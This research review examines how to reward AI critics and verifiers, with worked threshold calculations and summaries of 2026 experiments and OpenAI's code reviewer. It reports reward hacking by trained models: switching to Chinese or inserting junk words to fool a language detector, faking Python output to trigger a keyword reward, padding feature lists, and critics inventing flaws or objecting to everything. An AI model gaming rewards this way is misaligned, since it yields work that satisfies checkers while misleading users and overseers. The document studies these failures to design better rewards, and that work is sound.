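Suppose each gain or loss is 1 point, the judge is always right, and the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability w. On average, objecting earns w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, and agreeing earns −w. Objecting is therefore better when w is above one third. This threshold is much higher than zero, but lower than the 50% threshold under a verdict-only reward, because the critic also loses a point for approving a wrong answer.

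The threshold depends on how often the judge believes false objections. It falls to 20% if the judge believes a quarter of them. If the judge believes half, the threshold is zero again, and the critic would do best to object to everything, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. Kenton and colleagues also tried a version of their debate that allowed draws, and it did no better than training the author with no critic. They give few details of that experiment, so it is weak evidence about Elasky and colleagues' proposal.

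Another option is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the true verdict, whichever side that favours. Kenton and colleagues tried this with answer keys and a fixed set of solutions. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify the solutions well when it was rewarded for its own verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change to provide a useful signal.

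Judges sometimes punish invented flaws without being told to. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training by sampling fifty critiques of each solution and favouring those that most lowered the judge's opinion of it. To save money, the group gave the critics no private reasoning before they wrote. The critics often listed several flaws, admitted that these weren't flaws, and only then found a real one. By then the judge trusted the critic less and might discount the real flaw too. This penalty works only if the judge can tell that the earlier claims were false, which it could here because the critic had said so.

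### Flaws that no test can show

A test can't show that a function has a misleading name, that a class does too many jobs, or that a proof is hard to follow. Other flaws depend on context the checker lacks, such as a team's decision to stop using a library. Long arguments can also be hard to check. Elasky and colleagues mention the worry that a debater could persuade a judge with an argument too complicated for the judge to evaluate.

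Tests can also be wrong about the flaws they do cover. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues noticed that the arguments exposed mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests. In those cases, a critic rewarded only by the tests would have lost reward for correct criticisms.

If developers reward a critic only for claims it can prove, it will probably stop reporting the others. Suppose a proven claim gains 1 point and an unproven one loses 1. A critic is 90% sure that a design will cause trouble, but even if the trouble is real, the critic has only a 40% chance of writing a test that shows it. The claim would be proven 36% of the time and lose 0.28 points on average. A suspected crash that is only 60% likely to be real, but easy to demonstrate if it is, would gain about 0.2. The critic therefore scores higher by reporting the less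 certain crash and leaving out the design problem it is almost sure about.

Developers could penalize only claims that a check refutes and give 0 to claims that it can't settle. The critic then wouldn't be penalized for reporting a design flaw that can't be checked, but it wouldn't be rewarded either, so even a small penalty per claim would train it to leave the flaw out. If raters reward the unsettled claims instead, the critic has the same incentives for those claims as in preference training. It could also replace invented problems that a check would refute with vaguer ones. For example, a critic that can't prove that a loop crashes could call the loop "fragile", which no test can refute.

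When a claim can't be fully checked, it helps to check the parts that can be. If a critic objects that a new function duplicates an old one, a program can confirm that the old one exists and compare their outputs, leaving a person to decide whether the duplication matters. If the critic says a change breaks the team's conventions, it can quote the rule and name the file. A text search would have caught the quotations that Kenton and colleagues' critic made up.

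None of these experiments measured whether critics trained on provable claims stop commenting on design. The test agent in ExecCritic wrote tests only for bugs that someone had already reported, so it never had to choose what to criticise. The closest evidence is that CriticGPT learned to leave out the kinds of error that its contractors rarely planted. A reward based only on tests could have a stronger effect, because comments about design would never earn it.

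## How heavily should false alarms be penalised?

A critic that loses points for every false alarm and gets none for silence can avoid all losses by never reporting anything. If the penalty is too small, the critic can raise its expected score by guessing, and if it is too large, reporting even a well-founded problem lowers that score. The right size depends on who uses the critique. A developer loses time checking a false alarm. When the critic's verdict is only a training reward for another model, nobody has to read the objection, but a false one can teach that model bad habits.

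### What a comment is worth to a human reader

For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more than the trouble it causes. They express this as

(chance correct × cost saved) − cost of checking − (chance wrong × cost of a false alarm)

The cost saved is the harm the developer avoids by fixing the bug. The cost of checking applies whether the comment is right or wrong. The last term covers the further damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless change to working code.

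Suppose catching a bug saves 10 hours of work, checking a comment takes 1 hour, and a false alarm wastes another 4. If the comment is correct with probability p, it saves an average of 10p − 1 − 4(1 − p) hours, or 14p − 5. The critic should therefore comment when p is above 5/14, about 36%.

Now suppose the flaw is trivial and fixing it saves only 1 unit. The value of reporting it becomes 5p − 5, which is negative if the claim is doubtful and zero if it is certainly true, so reporting a nitpick never gains anything. The earlier calculation of the reporting threshold left out the effort of checking claims, so true nitpicks were still worth reporting despite the penalty for false claims.

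The threshold moves a long way with the stakes. These examples all keep the cost of a false alarm at 4.

| Cost saved | Cost of checking | Comment when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 36% |
| 10 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | never worth it |

A critic that attaches a test reproducing the bug makes its claims easier to check, so it can reasonably report ones it is less sure of. Without such a test, checking can take a lot of work, and it can be hard to predict how much. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described several comments that looked wrong at first, even though they were on code Trębacz knew well. It took an hour of digging to see that one of them was right.

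The formula also treats each comment separately, although readers lose patience as false alarms add up. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, so even its correct warnings don't help. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall to get fewer false alarms.

### How a penalty overshoots

A developer could use these figures as a training reward. In the 36% example, a true claim would earn 9 (10 saved, minus 1 for checking) and a false one would lose 5. That works if raters always recognise false claims, but if they catch only half, every guess earns a positive reward on average, as in the earlier threshold calculation.

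Raising the penalty from 5 to 19 corrects this, because a false claim then again loses 5 on average. But the larger penalty also applies to true claims that a rater wrongly rejects. The table shows the threshold under both arrangements.

| Share of true claims that raters reject | Raters catch every false claim, penalty 5 | Raters catch half, penalty 19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 10% | 40% | 45% |
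| 30% | 51% | 89% |
| One third | 54% | nothing is worth reporting |

In the bottom right cell, a claim that the critic knows to be true gains 9 two times out of three and loses 19 the third time. That is an average loss of 0.3, so the critic does best to stay silent. A harsher penalty therefore can't always make up for careless raters, because a rater who misses false claims is likely to misjudge true ones too. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to evaluate review comments, and Trębacz said they still found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs.

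Training can also lead a critic that would have become useful to report almost nothing. Suppose that early in training only 30% of a critic's claims are true and it can't yet tell which. If a true claim earns 9 and a false one earns −5, the average reward per claim is −0.8, so the critic learns to make fewer claims. Common training methods learn by comparing the rewards of several outputs for the same prompt, so they learn nothing from a group of critiques that are all empty and get the same reward. If only 1% of critiques contain a claim, a group of 16 has no claims 85% of the time.

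*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) argues that this kind of training can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. A critic that never reports problems may therefore stay silent even after the developer lowers the penalty. The developer could start with a small penalty and raise it as precision improves, which might avoid this but would allow some guessing at the start.

No experiment described here produced a critic that stopped reporting problems altogether. The critic trained by Xi and colleagues came closest. It became too conservative under two of the three rewards they compared, but it still corrected some wrong answers.

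### What changed when OpenAI trained for fewer false alarms

GPT-5-Codex is a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained further on software engineering, including code review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated the correctness and importance of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Comments from GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those from GPT-5.

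Part of the difference comes from what the models could see. With a default prompt and only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the whole codebase helped, and Trębacz and colleagues report that dedicated training improved the results further. Neither account describes the reward, so we can't tell how large a penalty OpenAI used for false alarms, or whether it used an explicit one.

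The trained reviewer made no comment on 64% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this figure counts an easy renaming the same as a serious fix.

Giving the reviewer more computing time can also reduce false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues varied this time and found that the reviewer caught a large share of the known serious bugs even on a small budget. More time mostly improved its calibration and cut its false alarms. They tested it only on problems that people had already confirmed, so they couldn't tell from this whether a longer review also finds new bugs.

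Users can then shift the balance with instructions. When Trębacz and colleagues told the model to output only "the most critical and certain breaking issues", precision rose and recall fell. Asking for as many findings as possible had the opposite effect. Teams can put standing guidelines for a whole codebase or a single package in a file called AGENTS.md, and a developer can ask for a review that concentrates on security. Adjustable instructions suit the cost formula, since a bug in a payment system and a bug in a throwaway script call for different thresholds.

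However, instructions only move the reviewer along its existing tradeoff between precision and recall. A later model, GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the codebase and special scaffolding, had higher precision and higher recall than GPT-5. That gain came from better distinguishing real flaws from imaginary ones, which changing the penalty alone cannot achieve.

### When the critic's verdict trains another model

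Trębacz and colleagues reverse their priorities when the critic's verdict rewards the author model, which writes the answers. They think this critic should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it is over-sensitive. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what a developer intended.

In terms of the cost formula, checking takes up nobody's attention, and a false alarm withholds the reward from one good answer. A missed bug rewards a bad answer, and the author may learn to repeat it. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that an author trained too hard to please such a critic may learn "overly cautious or stylised outputs that frustrate users", so they train the reviewer for human readers as a separate task.

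They offer no experiment for either claim. Several groups published relevant experiments in 2026, but they mostly studied verifiers, which accept or reject an answer without writing a critique. In these studies, a false alarm means rejecting a right answer, and a miss means accepting a wrong one.

The simplest theory treats both errors as equally harmful. Rad and colleagues assume that the verifier rejects each right answer with a fixed probability a and accepts each wrong answer with a fixed probability m. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns m. The difference between them, which is what the author learns from, is

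J = 1 − a − m

A perfect verifier has J = 1. If J is lower but still positive, the author improves more slowly, needing roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5. If J is zero, the reward carries no information, and if J is negative, the author gets worse. A strict verifier with 30% false alarms and 10% misses has J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, and a lenient one with 10% false alarms and 30% misses has the same J.

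The full version of the theory does distinguish the two verifiers, because the training method also divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The strength of the learning signal is therefore J divided by that standard deviation. Here is the calculation for each verifier.

| Share of the author's answers that are wrong | Strict (30% false alarms, 10% misses) | Lenient (10% false alarms, 30% misses) |
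|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.64 |

When most answers are wrong, a lenient verifier gives many undeserved rewards, which outnumber the few deserved ones. When most are right, a strict verifier's false alarms similarly outnumber its correct rejections. So in theory, an over-sensitive verifier is better for an author that usually fails and worse for one that usually succeeds.

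Two experiments fit this pattern. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and corrupted the test results at random. Most of the model's programs were wrong throughout, so strictness should help. *Checking the Checkers* compares their runs at J = 0.3. The model scored 16.0 out of 100 when most of the errors in the test results were false alarms, 14.6 when most were misses, and 20.8 with clean rewards. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with the opposite result on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that even small models mostly get right. There, random false alarms did more damage than random misses.

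Real critics may get worse as the author improves. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier without an answer key that rejected 68% of a weak author's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong author's. Its false alarms were also mainly on hard problems, where it rejected 49% of right answers, compared with under 1% on the easiest. An author trained on these verdicts would often lose reward for solving hard problems, the rare successes it could learn most from.

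### How much random error training tolerates

Random verification errors do fairly little harm to training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. With a set probability, they inverted every test result for a group of answers at once. At rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within about one point of the score from training without these errors, although the uncertainty allows a loss of a little over four points.

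Inverting a whole group is a mild kind of error for a critic to make, because it reverses the learning signal for one step and the more numerous correct groups outweigh it. A critic usually misjudges one answer and not the next, which scrambles the ranking within the group. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of individual answers or tests instead, the final score fell from 88.4 to 86.3 and 85.2 respectively, though they ran each of those versions only twice.

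They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0 for real tests. Both judges approved over 90% of the programs that really passed, so false alarms were rare, but the small judge's approvals were more often wrong. During training with the small judge, the reward kept rising after the real score had started to fall.

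Plesner and colleagues don't claim that this favours strictness, although it seems to. They trained once with each judge, the judges differ in more than leniency, and each judged programs by a different author.

### Errors that the author can learn to trigger

Real verifiers' errors usually depend on something in the answer, whereas in the theory they depend only on whether the answer is right. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and gave them to four programs that check mathematics answers. In one widely used configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections within the range of formats it is supposed to handle. For example, it accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Another program accepted every answer that was off by one when the true answer was at least 10,000, and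 rejected every such answer when the true answer was smaller.

An author can learn to avoid or exploit such patterns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built them into a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters.

The harshest verifier rejected every answer written in English, right or wrong. At first it rejected nearly all right answers, so J was close to zero and the theory would predict almost no learning. Training started slowly, but accuracy then recovered. Qwen had learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model, OLMo, had learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

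Other verifiers accepted wrong answers. One gave full reward to any response containing the word "python". The models rarely wrote that word at first, so the initial error rate was low and J was close to 1. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* reports that its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model mostly added the word to otherwise sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

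So false alarms did less harm than the theory predicted, and misses did much more. Whether a pattern leads to collapse depends on how often the author already produces it, and on whether the behaviour that comes with it helps or hurts. In another test, Egashira and colleagues first accepted wrong answers close to the true one, then only those on one side of it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training went worse because the author learned to consistently overshoot or undershoot.

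This supports OpenAI's preference for over-sensitive critics, because the author model can escape a false alarm without giving up correctness. But it does so by changing how it writes. Egashira and colleagues measured only whether the sums were right, so a correct answer in Chinese counts as a success, though a user who asked in English would disagree. The experiment is therefore the clearest evidence for OpenAI's warning about stylised outputs.

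The cautious outputs could arise in a similar way. Suppose a critic objects to every function that doesn't check its inputs, including functions whose inputs are always valid. The author can satisfy it by adding checks everywhere. The programs still pass their tests and the reward rises, but the code gets longer and harder to read. None of these experiments would detect this harm. They also wouldn't count the critic's objections as errors if a few of the checks were useful, so a nitpicking critic might score as accurate while teaching the author to add needless checks.

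False alarms have a different effect when the author can't avoid them by writing differently. If a critic rejects every proof that uses a particular valid method, the author gets no reward for using that method and will abandon it. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects all answers in one subject, the author can learn nothing in that subject.

Occasionally using an exact verifier helps with missed errors. Using one on every tenth step mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but the run that had collapsed needed one on every second step. Even then, the author usually kept the habit that triggered the error and learned to combine it with correct work.

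### Rewards that count only what the critic finds

The verifier experiments test an author's reward, but Arunkumar and colleagues studied a task closer to a critic's job, in which a model must list reasons and can list too many.

They used small programs that allow or block an action by an AI agent according to ten features, such as the tool it is trying to use and its authorization level. The model had to explain each decision by naming the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. Naming an irrelevant feature is like reporting an invented problem, and omitting a relevant one is like missing a flaw.

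Their exact reward, apart from small deductions for length and for stating the wrong decision, combines precision and recall into one number called F1, which is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three features matter and the model names eight, including those three, its recall is 100%, its precision is 37.5% and its F1 is 0.55. If it names only those three, its F1 is 1. A reward based on recall alone gives both lists the maximum score.

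The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on flawed versions of it, then scored every result with the exact reward. The starting score was 0.731. Where two figures appear, they come from two runs.

| Training reward | Final exact score | Features named, first steps to last |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
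| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Exact, but misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| Exact, but for a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |

The recall-only reward and the one that checked for sufficiency both favoured padding, and the model began to pad its answers within 150 steps. On the held-out cases, it scored 0.974 under the recall-only reward, but its exact score was 0.692. This is direct evidence of the incentive behind long lists of flaws.

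Arunkumar and colleagues call a flawed reward optimistic if it is higher than the exact score on average, and pessimistic if it is lower. They conclude that models exploit optimistic rewards, while pessimistic ones only weaken learning, and they advise developers to err towards pessimistic rewards when they have to choose. For the same amount of misranking, the optimistic rewards did 2.3 times as much damage as the pessimistic ones.

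The table supports a weaker version of that advice. The reward that misread features at random was pessimistic, yet the models trained on it finished about as low as those that had learned to pad. They got worse than they were at the start, though they didn't pick up a bad habit. The reward with a missing rule was also pessimistic, scoring the models' explanations at around 0.6 and 0.5 near the end of training, when their real scores were above 0.8. It did little or no harm, because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones. Strictness is therefore safe when it lowers all scores together, but harmful when it lowers them at random, regardless of how good the answers are.

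The amount of damage is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated the work with different software and two models of about 4 billion parameters, the sufficiency reward lowered the score by between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. They tested several possible reasons for the gap, and none accounted for it. The recall-only reward did reproduce the padding, adding nearly three features per explanation and lowering the score by 0.12. The wider literature also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. In *Checking the Checkers*, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, rarely with more than 32 billion parameters and mostly on mathematics.

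Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a precision term to any reward based on recall. F1, which combines the two, would discourage most padding by a critic. Suppose one flaw is certain and a second claim is true with probability p. Leaving the second claim out scores 1 − p/3 on average, and including it scores 2/3 + p/3, so including it raises the expected score only if p is above 50%. The precision term may still be too weak in some settings. On a set of real access policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest F1 of any version, 0.779, despite having one of the lowest precisions.

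F1 also leaves open how to score critiques of sound answers. Recall is undefined when there are no flaws to find, so the developer has to choose a separate reward for reporting nothing. Suppose a critic has a single doubtful claim about a program that is otherwise sound. It earns 1 for reporting a real flaw, w for staying silent about a sound program, and nothing for a false alarm or a missed flaw. Reporting has the higher expected reward when p, the probability that the flaw is real, is above w/(1 + w). If w is 1, the threshold is 50%. To match the human reader who wants to hear about anything above 36%, w should be about 5/9. A developer who wants an over-sensitive critic for training another model, with a threshold of 10%, should set w to 1/9.
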